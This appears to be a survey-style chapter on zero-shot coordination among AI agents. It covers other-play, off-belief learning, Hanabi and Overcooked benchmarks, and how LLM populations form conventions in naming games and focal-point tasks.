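The expected reward is 0.11 when *p* is 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when *p* is 1. Always pulling the odd lever would be the best rule even if its reward were only 0.12.

A player doesn't need to be confident that her partner reasons this way. If he pulls the 0.9 lever with probability *q* and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, the 0.9 lever earns her 0.9*q* on average and each of the others earns her (1 − *q*)/9. The 0.9 lever is better whenever *q* is above about 11%, whereas a stag hunter needs to be two-thirds sure that her partner will also hunt stag.

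But *q* is zero if the partner learned by self-play, because self-play never settles on the 0.9 lever. Treutlein and colleagues note that an agent trained to do its best with a mixture of self-play agents would pick randomly among the other nine levers. Which lever strangers should choose therefore depends on whether their designers were trying to make them coordinate with strangers.

### Other-play

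Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, changes what the agents practise for. Write *J*(π₁, π₂) for the average total reward when the two players use policies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-play looks for the pair with the highest average value of

*J*(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ is a random relabelling of the game that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine 1-point levers and leaves the 0.9 lever where it is. A pair that always pulls the same 1-point lever scores 1 in self-play but only 1/9 in other-play.

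Training works as follows:

1. The designer specifies which parts of the game are interchangeable.
2. At the start of each episode, the program draws a separate random relabelling for each agent.
3. Each agent observes and acts through its own relabelling, while the game underneath stays the same.
4. The agents learn from their rewards with any ordinary self-play algorithm.

An agent can't rely on a convention like "pull the third lever" because its partner's third lever keeps changing during training. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, agents trained this way learned to pull the lever worth 0.9, and they also scored 0.9 with partners they hadn't trained with.

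The argument for other-play is that designers without shared labels can't control which of several equivalent versions of a policy their agents learn. If several levers are each worth 1 point, for example, an agent is as likely to learn to pull one as another. Other-play finds the policy that does best under this constraint, so if one designer uses it, the other can't do better than to use it too. This holds only if all the best policies under other-play are compatible with one another.

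### Hanabi

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game that has become a standard test of coordination. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and must work together to play the cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5. Each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited number of hints to point out all her partner's cards of one colour or number. Each card played correctly scores a point, for a maximum of 25, and three mistakes end the game.

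Hints are so scarce that players benefit from giving them extra meanings. A pair trained by self-play might learn that a hint about red means "play your newest card", which a stranger would not know. The five colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them separately for each agent.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the random starting point and the design of the neural network. Some agents also had to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, which encourages them to rely on facts:

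| Training method | Score with own partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **Other-play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **Self-play with card prediction** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **Other-play with card prediction** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with their own partners are almost identical and give no hint of how badly the self-play agents do with strangers.

The researchers then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played once with the best other-play agent and once with a strong self-play agent, without being told anything about either. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points scored before a third mistake. Three mistakes ended 45% of the games with the other-play agent and 85% of those with the self-play agent. Each deck was used once with each agent,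 and the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three.

Other-play removes only the conventions that depend on telling interchangeable things apart. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't affect this rule, but a stranger would find it just as obscure as a rule that depends on a particular colour.

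### When other-play leaves a tie

Treutlein and colleagues found a further problem in a game where two players each choose between two identical levers over two rounds. In each round, both gain 1 if their choices match and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees the other's choice.

Agents with no shared history can only guess in the first round. If they match, they can guarantee another match by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they miss, they have to guess again. When both players follow the same rule, they average 0 in the first round and 0.5 in the second, whichever rule it is, so the two rules score equally under other-play. But a player who repeats and a player who switches will always miss after a match, so they average −0.5 in the second round. If training produces each rule half the time, separately trained players average 0 in the second round,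 which is no better than guessing.

Treutlein and colleagues defined a label-free coordination game in which each designer receives the same problem with its labels randomly changed, trains a full set of agents on it and contributes one of them to the final team. They proved that other-play is not always the best algorithm for this game, but that it is if the designers also share a way of breaking ties.

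In one method, each designer trains several sets of policies with other-play, assigns each set a number and keeps the set with the highest. The number is computed by a neural network with random weights from records of play, which are rewritten so that the labels don't matter. In experiments on two small games, choosing among up to 32 sets brought cross-play scores close to the best possible.

This works only if every designer uses the same random network. A different network might lead agents to switch rather than repeat. The designers could not agree on a lever, so they have agreed on a set of random numbers, which is an equally arbitrary convention. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the label-free game does not capture what zero-shot coordination was meant to achieve. They suggested letting designers share only high-level ideas for an algorithm, not code, parameters or random seeds,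 though they admitted that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

Agents can break some ties by choosing the simpler option, such as repeating what worked instead of switching, but other ties have no obvious choice. In Treutlein and colleagues' second game, one player has an extra task in the last round, so the two players are no longer interchangeable. After a miss, either could be the one to move to a different lever. Other-play picks one of them, but the researchers thought it more sensible for both to randomise, even though this scores lower than a rule the players could somehow agree on.

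### What designers could share

How well strangers can coordinate depends on what their designers have in common. In the lever game:

| What the designers share | What must be common knowledge | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Code and labels** | The program, and which lever each name refers to | 1 |
| **An algorithm but no labels** | The algorithm, the rules of the game and any tie-break | 0.9 |
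| **General ideas only** | The ideas, and that everyone will try to apply them | 0.9 if both apply them alike |
| **Nothing** | Nothing | 0.11 with a self-play agent |

Designers who share code and labels can get their agents to any equilibrium, because they can write the same rule, such as "pull lever 1", into every agent. This rule is effectively a social law. It fails if one designer numbers the levers from the left and another numbers them from the right.

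Without shared labels, an agreed algorithm can reach only the outcomes that the game's structure singles out, such as the odd 0.9 lever. If several outcomes tie, the designers must also agree on a tie-break. In practice, the players can coordinate with less than common knowledge, since the 0.9 lever is worth pulling for any player who thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that her partner will pull it.

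When designers share only general ideas, coordination depends on each of them turning those ideas into similar behaviour. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) added a short "coordination-friendly definition" to language models' instructions. They used it to instruct each model to avoid any signal that could be replaced by an equivalent one, and any division of roles that could just as well be reversed. When two copies of the same model played together, choosing each move as they went, the definition reduced failures in six of nine small games for one model and in five for another. It helped much less when models had to write a complete program in advance.

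The definition also made models too cautious. They kept taking the safe option in games where they could have formed a convention with their partners as they played. Forming a convention in these games requires players to make an arbitrary choice and stick to it, but the definition rules out arbitrary choices.

### Off-belief learning

A designer can also avoid arbitrary conventions by controlling how agents interpret each other's actions. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, which a barrier hides from Bob. She can turn on a light without penalty, accept a penalty of 5 to remove the barrier, or end the game for a payoff of 1. Bob can guess the animal, which earns the pair 10 if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or decline for a payoff of 0.5.

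Agents trained by self-play use the light as a code. The light means "cat" in about half of the training runs and "dog" in the rest, so pairs from separate runs earn 10 or lose 10 about equally often. If Alice removes the barrier, the pair earns 5 for certain without needing a code.

Off-belief learning starts from a fixed policy, usually one that acts at random. At every step, an agent chooses the best action assuming that all past actions came from the starting policy and all future actions will come from the policy it is learning. A random Alice would turn on the light as often for a cat as for a dog, so Bob treats the light as meaningless. If he can't see the animal, a guess is worth 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5. Alice can expect 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game and 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes the barrier.

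Level-k reasoning, which also begins with a random player, doesn't lead to this solution. A level-1 Alice thinks that Bob will act at random after her move as well as before it. Paying 5 to show him the animal would then be a waste, so she ends the game for 1.

Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning has only one possible result for a given starting policy and a given setting for how strongly agents favour better actions. Separate training runs should therefore produce the same policy, without designers having to list the game's symmetries. Designers can even use different starting policies and get the same result, as long as those policies ignore private information.

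The proof applies when players take turns. If they move at the same time, off-belief learning in a one-round game is the same as self-play. The designer can put the moves in a fixed order and hide the first move from the second player, but the order may affect the result and becomes one more thing to agree on.

Agents can also agree on a bad policy. Suppose the strangers at the ten levers use off-belief learning with a random starting policy and a fixed order of moves. The second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, so she expects 0.1 points from a 1-point lever and 0.09 from the 0.9-point lever. She picks at random among the nine 1-point levers, the first player's best response is to do the same, and they earn about 0.11 points on average.

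Hanabi suits the method much better, because players take turns and hints give facts about the cards. The first level of off-belief learning treats a hint about red only as information about which cards are red. It scored 20.92 with its own partner and 20.85 in cross-play. Hu and colleagues then used each level as the starting policy for the next, so agents could gradually learn to infer more from a hint. The fourth level scored 24.10 with its own partner and 23.76 in cross-play, compared with 24.14 and 21.77 for other-play on the same kind of network. With a program trained to imitate human players, the fourth level scored 16.76 and other-play scored 8.55.

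### Joining an existing group

With off-belief learning alone, a new driver would not know which side of the road the locals use, but could find out by watching a few cars. Lerer and Peysakhovich let their agents learn from observation in a similar way. They recorded what members of an existing group did in a few situations. Then they trained a new set of agents in simulation, rewarding them as usual but also pushing them to copy the recorded actions when those situations came up. Finally, they placed one of the new agents in the original group.

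In the traffic game, 20 observations, two for each of the ten drivers, were enough to get the new agents driving on the correct side. An agent that only imitated those 20 actions drove badly because it had not learned how to act in any other situation. Self-play teaches the agent how to drive, and the observations only have to identify which of two conventions is in use.

An agent needs more data to identify which language a group uses than to identify which side of the road it drives on. A new speaker could learn the language's three symbols by imitation alone, but a new listener also had to learn how to move to the landmark. Imitation alone failed badly for listeners, but combining self-play with a fairly small number of observations worked well.

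Observations can also lead agents to a convention they would rarely find on their own. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's stag hunt, two agents on a grid earned a reward of 1 for each plant they gathered and 5 each for reaching a stag together. Agents trained by ordinary self-play did not learn to hunt the stag in any run. Agents given a moderate number of observations of stag hunters often did, and they then hunted successfully with partners they had never met. They earned more than pairs who had trained together without observations.

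The researchers proved a related result for two-player games in which an agent gains more from following a convention the more closely its partner follows it. If agents start by copying the observed actions and then repeatedly make the best reply to each other, the observations never shrink the basin of attraction of the observed convention, and some enlarge it. The method assumes that the existing group has settled on an equilibrium. Agents would learn less from watching a group that had not, such as drivers in a town where half the cars kept left.

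### Playing with people

People who meet as strangers may share conventions they learned over years of playing with others. Much of Hanabi's online community uses the H-group conventions, a collection of strategies that players learn and combine. An agent that does well with copies of itself may still misread a player who uses these conventions.

Testing every new agent on people is slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built artificial partners for their *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They trained programs to imitate players in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games, then improved them by self-play while penalising them for straying too far from human play. Entrants can study only 3,079 of the human games. They play 1,000 games with the artificial partners over the internet and can't inspect them. The first results for two players were:

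| Entrant | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Off-belief learning** | 21.04 |
| **Best reply to an imitation of human players** | 19.41 |
| **Training with a varied population of partners** | 14.01 |
| **Other-play** | 13.91 |
| **Self-play** | 10.16 |
| **DeepSeek-R1, given the H-group conventions** | 9.91 |
| **Imitation of the 1,858 available two-player games** | 2.12 |

The artificial partners averaged 22.76 when playing with each other. Off-belief learning came close to this without using any human games, while pure imitation of a small sample did worst. Other-play's median score was 19, far above its average, because it usually coordinated well but sometimes made a third mistake, which reduces the score to zero. DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training for Hanabi, played only 100 games. It scored 5.43 without the conventions, but its 14.62 was the highest score in the three-player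 table, which did not include off-belief learning.

High scores with these partners don't guarantee success with people, and Dizdarević and colleagues say that games with human players are still needed to validate them. People also find it hard to coordinate with strangers. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports a test in which people played Hanabi with unfamiliar partners, either human experts or one of two AI agents trained with human data. Both agents scored higher than the experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours. The experts still seemed to do better when paired with each other, though each group was small.

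### Many kitchens

An agent that trains in only one environment can learn conventions that depend on that environment's details, such as always walking clockwise around a particular table. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) therefore trained agents by self-play across many environments. The agents learned to work with new partners, including people, in environments they had never seen. The researchers concluded that self-play can be enough for coordination with strangers.

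A later experiment suggests that varying the environment during training doesn't remove every convention. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two agents had to go to the same one of two goals, and they varied the goals' locations during training. Agents trained by self-play coped well with new locations but did much worse with new partners, presumably because they and their new partners had learned different ways of choosing a goal.

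Zhang, Liang and colleagues' own method also varies the partners. They first train several agents by self-play across many environments and save copies from early, middle and late in training. A new agent then practises with all these partners in all these environments while learning to predict what will happen next, which depends partly on what its partner does. It scored about twice as much with new partners and new goal locations as agents trained with varied environments alone.

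They also tested it with 73 people on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and must divide the work. The new agent earned more with people than any of the five alternatives, although it had never trained in either of the two kitchens and four of the alternatives had. Participants also rated it the most adaptable. It adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was competent enough to help fill that pot, and otherwise finished filling another pot itself.

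### Programs written by language models

On 30 November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues reported in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that recent language models can write programs that coordinate well with unfamiliar partners. Each model received the rules of a game and instructions to write, within two hours, a program that would work with independently written partners. The model could test its program only against itself. Every run started afresh with differently worded instructions, and the finished program played without further help from the model.

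On a harder version of Overcooked, the programs beat the earlier methods in cross-play in all six kitchens. In one kitchen where partners have to form a convention as they play, ordinary self-play scored 145 with its own partner and −81 in cross-play. Other-play scored 121 and −3, and programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 and 172. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together. In Yokai, a cooperative card game, Fable's programs averaged 6.9 in cross-play when players had imperfect memories, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people in a small sample of games.

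Hayler and colleagues had found that programs written by earlier models, which had only one attempt at each program, often failed with unfamiliar partners even in very simple games. Chirra and colleagues let their models test and revise their programs, which seems to have been essential for consistently good results. They also found that weaker models wrote less compatible programs.

For Hanabi, they tried adding a written description of the basic H-group conventions. One of their test partners was a program from the Hanabi community that follows those conventions strictly. They also retested off-belief learning with the artificial partners from the 2025 challenge, and its score of 19.70 is the one to compare with the others here:

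| Agent | Cross-play | With the challenge's artificial partners | With the community's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Off-belief learning** | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| **Fable 5.1's programs** | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| **Fable 5.1's programs, given the conventions** | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| **Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program** | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

An agent trained with off-belief learning coordinates very well with copies of itself but poorly with a partner that reads special meanings into hints. A few pages of written conventions greatly raised Fable's score with that partner, but slightly lowered it with the more varied artificial partners. The agent in the last row learned by self-play but was also rewarded for choosing the moves that Astra's program would have made, given the conventions. It kept the skill gained from long practice, while the program determined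 which conventions it practised.

Agents like these may have more in common than their separate runs suggest. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge from the models' training data could help their programs coordinate. To check whether the models had memorised the tests, the researchers asked the models about the six kitchens. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of them, yet its programs beat all the earlier methods in those kitchens. The programs also worked well together in two newly designed kitchens. These results make memorised solutions an unlikely explanation, but they don't show how much the models rely on a shared background, such as similar ideas about how two cooks normally divide up a kitchen.

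## Which conventions do language models settle on, and why?

Language models such as GPT and Claude often interact without having trained together. Agents from two companies may have to settle on a file format or divide up a job, for example. But they have more in common than robots from different warehouses, because their developers trained them on much of the same human writing. People who grow up with that writing tend to find noon an obvious time to meet and Grand Central Station an obvious place, and a model trained on it might choose them too.

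### Amsterdam and Nottingham again

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the 14 questions that Bardsley and colleagues had asked people in Amsterdam and the 14 they had asked in Nottingham. Like the people, the models were asked to pick freely, guess another player's pick or try to match a partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. The researchers multiplied the coordination index by the number of options, so random choice would score 1, and identical answers to a question with five options would score 5.

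The main comparison pooled seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. When picking freely, the models agreed with one another more than people did. When trying to match, they held their own on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse than people on the Nottingham ones. Models from a single family coordinated better than the mixed group, because their answers varied less:

| Questions and task | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
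|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam, free to pick** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| **Amsterdam, trying to match** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham, free to pick** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| **Nottingham, trying to match** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The instruction to match changed people's answers much more than the models'. On the Nottingham questions, it raised people's score by almost 1 point and the Qwen models' by only 0.15. Much of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from similar default answers rather than from trying to match.

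Some of the models' answers would have surprised a human partner. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from a list of five times of the week, while the models split between two answers. People chose "win money" from a list of five prizes and scored 4.33, but the models often chose "win chocolate" and scored 2.71. People guessing each other's choice from the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 mostly said 2000, but many models said 1979 because it is the only prime number.

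To look for a pattern, Aharon and colleagues had another language model sort the options by what made them stand out, such as being unique, extreme or central. People's answers to the Nottingham questions covered most of these features, while those of GPT-oss-120B, the larger of the two GPT-oss models, were concentrated on central options.

Raising the GPT-oss models' reasoning level from low to medium or high didn't help, and sometimes lowered their scores. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, even though the order was random and its partner might have seen a different order.

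### Asking for the local answer

The results changed greatly when the prompt told the model that it was from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), that its partner was a person from the same city, and that it should choose what the two of them would like as people from there. With this "culture" prompt, the pooled models matched or beat people's scores in both cities, and nearly all of them chose Saturday night. The Qwen models' score on the Amsterdam questions rose from 1.92 to 2.80. Two other prompts, one recommending the odd one out and the other explaining several kinds of focal point, had little effect overall.

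The standard prompt described the partner as another language model, so some of the improvement may come from the change of partner rather than the mention of a city. The culture prompt could also mislead. GPT-oss-120B, at the high reasoning level, often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year.

Models that agree with each other don't necessarily agree with people. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida by a wide margin. Models that had been told to prefer the odd one out almost always chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. People and models scored almost the same when trying to match (2.88 and 2.86), but a person paired with a model would usually have failed to match.

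Aharon and colleagues measured this problem by mixing people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. On the Nottingham questions, when the goal was to match, the mixed group scored 0.87 lower than people alone. The culture prompt reduced the loss to 0.49, and the odd-one-out prompt increased it to 1.04. A designer who tests models only with other models could easily choose a prompt that makes them worse at coordinating with people.

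Models coordinated better with people when geometry provided the focal point. In a game called the Bargaining Table, two players each decide who should get each disk on a board. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Pairs of people earned about 51 points between them. When a GPT-oss model replaced one of the players, the pair earned about 61. A rule that gives each disk to the nearest player raised the total to about 66. The model came close to this result although nobody had told it to consider distance.

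### The naming game

Players who meet only once have to rely on what already stands out, but models that meet repeatedly can also learn from past interactions. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied this with 24 copies of the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each named one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt gave each agent a record of its last five interactions but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a group.

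Populations of every model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three generations of Llama, came to agree on one letter. All but the oldest model, Llama 2, did so by about round 15, when each agent had played about 30 times. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters became the convention much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. The reason is sometimes obvious. When Llama 3 agents could use the whole alphabet, nearly all of them started with A, and their groups always settled on it. When the agents chose from the list of ten letters, which didn't include A, individual agents based on Claude and Llama 2 showed no significant preference on their first move, but their groups still favoured particular letters. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias.

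### Where the preference comes from

A simpler version with two letters, Q and M, shows the process step by step. In 10,000 first moves, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. Yet M became the convention in all 40 groups.

On its second move, an agent nearly always copied the letter its partner had just used, so it kept its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. The four possible histories at this point were about equally likely, and averaging over them gives a 48.7% chance of choosing M, so the agents still had no overall preference.

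A difference appeared on the third move. Ashery and colleagues give the agents' choices after the eight most likely histories, which form four mirror-image pairs:

| First two interactions | Copied the partner's last letter if it was M | Copied the partner's last letter if it was Q |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed twice** | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| **Matched, then missed** | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| **Missed, then matched** | 100% | 99.6% |
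| **Matched twice** | 99.9% | 98.9% |

An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same figure in both columns. Llama 3.1 was more likely to switch to M than to Q, especially after two misses. Averaged over all eight histories, its chance of choosing M was 56.3%.

Llama 3.1 started with no preference between the letters, but it responded to them differently after mixed results, which a test of its first move would not have revealed. This difference is enough to start the group moving towards M. Agents then meet M more often, match on it more often and have more reason to repeat it.

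The other models' groups also favoured M. Llama 3's groups chose it in all 40 runs, Llama 2's in 36 and Claude's in 26. Claude's preference is less certain, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

### Can one agent predict the group?

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) compares individual agents' first choices with group outcomes for 11 word pairs and four models. Sometimes the group exaggerated an existing preference. Sometimes neutral agents formed a group with a clear preference, as when groups favoured "African" over "White". Sometimes the group reversed the individuals' preference. For example, individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

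Models can form different conventions even when their individual agents behave alike. Single agents from all four models had nearly the same tendency when choosing between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents mostly settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents mostly settled on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. With the pair "White" and "African", the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the groups grew. A few chance matches at the start can decide the outcome in a small group, but they average out in a large one, where the agents' tendencies decide it. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

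It is debatable whether such a predictable outcome is still a convention. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that it no longer counts as a norm, because rerunning the process always gives the same result. Its arbitrariness would be zero on O'Connor's measure. Lewis instead asked whether people would also have kept to the alternative if the others had followed it, and in some of these cases they would. Flint and colleagues show that a large group already using the less favoured word would sometimes keep using it, even though a group starting from nothing would never adopt it.

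A designer can predict a group's behavior from one agent, but only by testing much more than the agent's first choice. Flint and colleagues measured how likely each model was to choose each word after every history it could remember. With two words and five remembered interactions, there are 1,365 such histories. Groups simulated from these probabilities closely matched groups in which a real model made every choice. With ten words there would be about 10 billion histories, so in practice a designer would have to run the group or test only a sample of histories.

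### How easily can a minority change the convention?

Committed agents can overturn language models' conventions, as they can people's, but the number required varies enormously. Ashery and colleagues started with groups that all used one letter and added agents that always used the other:

| Model | Agents in the group | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
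|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3** | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| **Llama 3.1** | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| **Llama 2** | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

M was harder to replace than Q for the three models whose groups had favoured M most strongly. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, because an agent occasionally tried M and others quickly copied it. Once they all used M, occasional experiments with Q did not spread. In Claude groups, where neither letter had much of an advantage, it took five committed agents to switch the group in either direction.

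The models also differ in how readily they depart from a habit that has been working. But the comparison isn't exact, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three interactions while the others remembered five, and a shorter memory should make it easier to get a group to switch to a different convention.

A later replication also found that models vary widely in how large a committed minority it takes to overturn a convention. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the naming game on 12 fairly small open-weight models. Ten regularly formed conventions, and he tested committed minorities on nine. A minority of 20% was enough to overturn the convention in two models, while two others kept theirs even against 40%.

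The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention also depends on their position in the network. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated groups of 10,000 agents using probabilities that Flint and colleagues had measured. In a network where a few agents had many contacts, the median share needed was 3% when the committed agents took the best-connected places, 16% when they took random places and 35% when they took the least connected places.

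### When different models meet

All these groups consisted of copies of one model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed different models, including some released in 2026, in a naming game. A typical group had eight agents each from Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. The researchers gave each model its own meaningless label, such as "fmhja", and filled its agents' memories with 20 copies of that label. In each interaction, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory. The prompt didn't offer a reward or ask the agents to agree.

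Minegishi and colleagues ran 108 trials with each of seven model families, and in every family the strongest model's label won most often. When only two models from a family took part, in equal numbers, the larger one's label won 67% of trials for GPT-5 and 81% for Claude. The advantage seems to come from a difference in strength rather than from the brand, because when three models of similar size from different releases played together, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, fairly close to the one third expected by chance.

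The researchers attribute this to how consistently a model follows its own memory. If a label makes up 60% of an agent's memory, a weak model might produce it about 60% of the time, while a stronger model produces it more often. The stronger model's agents therefore keep using their own label for longer, and the weaker model's agents gradually adopt it.

Minegishi and colleagues gave each model a number, *w*, for how strongly it does this. If *x* is a label's share of what the whole group says, the label's pull is *wx*, where *w* belongs to the model that introduced it. A label spreads when its pull is above the group's average. The estimates for the Gemma 4 family were 3.44 for the largest model and 2.52 for the smallest. If only those two labels were in use, they would pull equally when

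3.44*x* = 2.52(1 − *x*),

which gives an *x* of about 0.42. Apart from chance, the larger model's label should win from any share above 42%. It has the larger basin of attraction, as hare hunting does in the stag hunt, although neither label pays more or is safer to use.

A designer who adds one powerful model to a team of cheaper ones could thus unintentionally change the team's conventions. But the experiment covers only single labels, and in a longer discussion agents could also give reasons for preferring one convention to another.

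### Training, prompts and interaction

A model's habits in the game come from its training. Developers choose the training text and then fine-tune the model to follow instructions, but probably nobody at Meta meant Llama to favour M. Fine-tuning may not be the cause. Ashery and colleagues tested the version of Llama 3.1 that had not been fine-tuned, using two random strings of characters, and it had no initial preference for either. By the second interaction, it was choosing one of them 63% of the time. A company that builds agents on someone else's model has even less control, and may be able to do little more than choose a different model.

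Training might also have taught the models about the naming game itself. According to Bin Tareaf, Barrie and Törnberg objected in 2025 that the agents could be repeating experiments they had read about. Ashery and colleagues answer that the game has no correct letter for a model to remember. This answer is convincing on why M beats Q, but less so on why the agents reach agreement at all, since a model could have read that players in such games usually do.

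The prompt is the easiest thing for a designer to change, but the effects can be hard to foresee. When Bin Tareaf described the character of one small model, Phi-3, in a table instead of a sentence, the share of its groups that formed a convention fell from 90% to zero, although the information was the same. A small version of Llama 3.1 went from never forming a convention to always forming one when the prompt described the agents as self-interested. But when Ashery and colleagues rewrote their prompt as a story and as a list of bullet points, Llama 3 groups still reached agreement and still favoured one option.

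The order in which options are listed can help agents coordinate. Bin Tareaf first showed all the agents ten names in the same order. When he gave each agent its own random order, seven of the eight models he tested still reached agreement every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. He concludes that the models relied mainly on shared preferences for certain names. The slowdown suggests that the common order also helped, so a designer who wants quick agreement could show every agent the options in the same order.

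The designer may also decide how many agents there are, how much they remember and who meets whom. These choices can affect the convention even if the model and the prompt stay the same. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, large groups of Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when anyone could meet anyone, but always agreed when each agent had four fixed neighbours. Groups of 100,000 GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he" always settled on "she" when anyone could meet anyone, and on "he" when each agent had four fixed neighbours.

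## What happens when designers want different conventions?

Companies that build agents for their own use will often care which convention is adopted, whereas robots in a narrow aisle can pass equally well on either side and strangers playing Hanabi share a single score. If two companies' agents exchange data, for example, each company may want its own file format to become the standard, even though either format would be better than having no standard. Focal points are less reliable when designers want different conventions, and designers who are all trying to be fair can still produce agents that fail to coordinate.

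### The Sears Tower

In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked people to imagine playing a game with a randomly chosen University of Chicago student. Each player would go to either the famous Sears Tower or the little-known AT&T Building across the street, and they would get $100 each if they met and nothing if they didn't. Ninety per cent chose the Sears Tower, so two players drawn at random would meet 82% of the time.

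Crawford and colleagues then changed the payoffs so that the players preferred different buildings. One would get $101 for meeting at the AT&T Building and $100 for meeting at the Sears Tower, and the other the reverse. This $1 difference cut the chance of meeting to 52%, hardly better than choosing at random, and a $10 difference cut it to 50%.

Nobody received any money in these pilot games, so the researchers ran a paid version in which the options were simply X and Y. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* gives the results, with player 1's payoff first:

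| Both choose X | Both choose Y | Player 1s who chose X | Player 2s who chose X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$5, $5** | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| **$5, $5.10** | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| **$5, $6** | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| **$5, $10** | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

Most players chose the option that was better for their partner when the difference was ten cents, and the option that was better for themselves when it was a dollar or more. Both tendencies led pairs to mismatch more often than they matched.

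Team reasoners would have ignored the ten cents and chosen X. Crawford and colleagues instead proposed a level-k model in which unreflective players lean slightly towards their own favourite. Suppose a player thinks there is a 52% chance that her partner will choose his own favourite. Choosing his favourite too earns her 0.52 × $5, or $2.60, on average. Choosing her own earns 0.48 × $5.10, or $2.45, when the difference is ten cents, and 0.48 × $6, or $2.88, when it is a dollar. She therefore chooses his favourite in the ten-cent game and her own in the dollar game. If he reasons the same way, they fail to coordinate in both. The model accounts for this reversal, but with these payoffs only if her estimate is between about 50.5% and 54.5%.

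Later experiments mostly confirm that conflict weakens focal points, though how much depends on the setting. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews several of them. Melanie Parravano and Odile Poulsen broadly replicated the results in 2015 and found that tripling the stakes didn't help players with different favourites. Conflict weakened focal points less in a 2013 experiment with the Bargaining Table, where two players each claimed disks and got nothing if they claimed the same one. When the disks were worth 6 and 5, about three-quarters of players claimed the disk nearer to them, including those who got the smaller amount by doing so. Pairs earned 65% of the available money, compared with 49% when neither disk was clearly nearer to either player. When the disks were worth 10 and 1, nearness made almost no difference.

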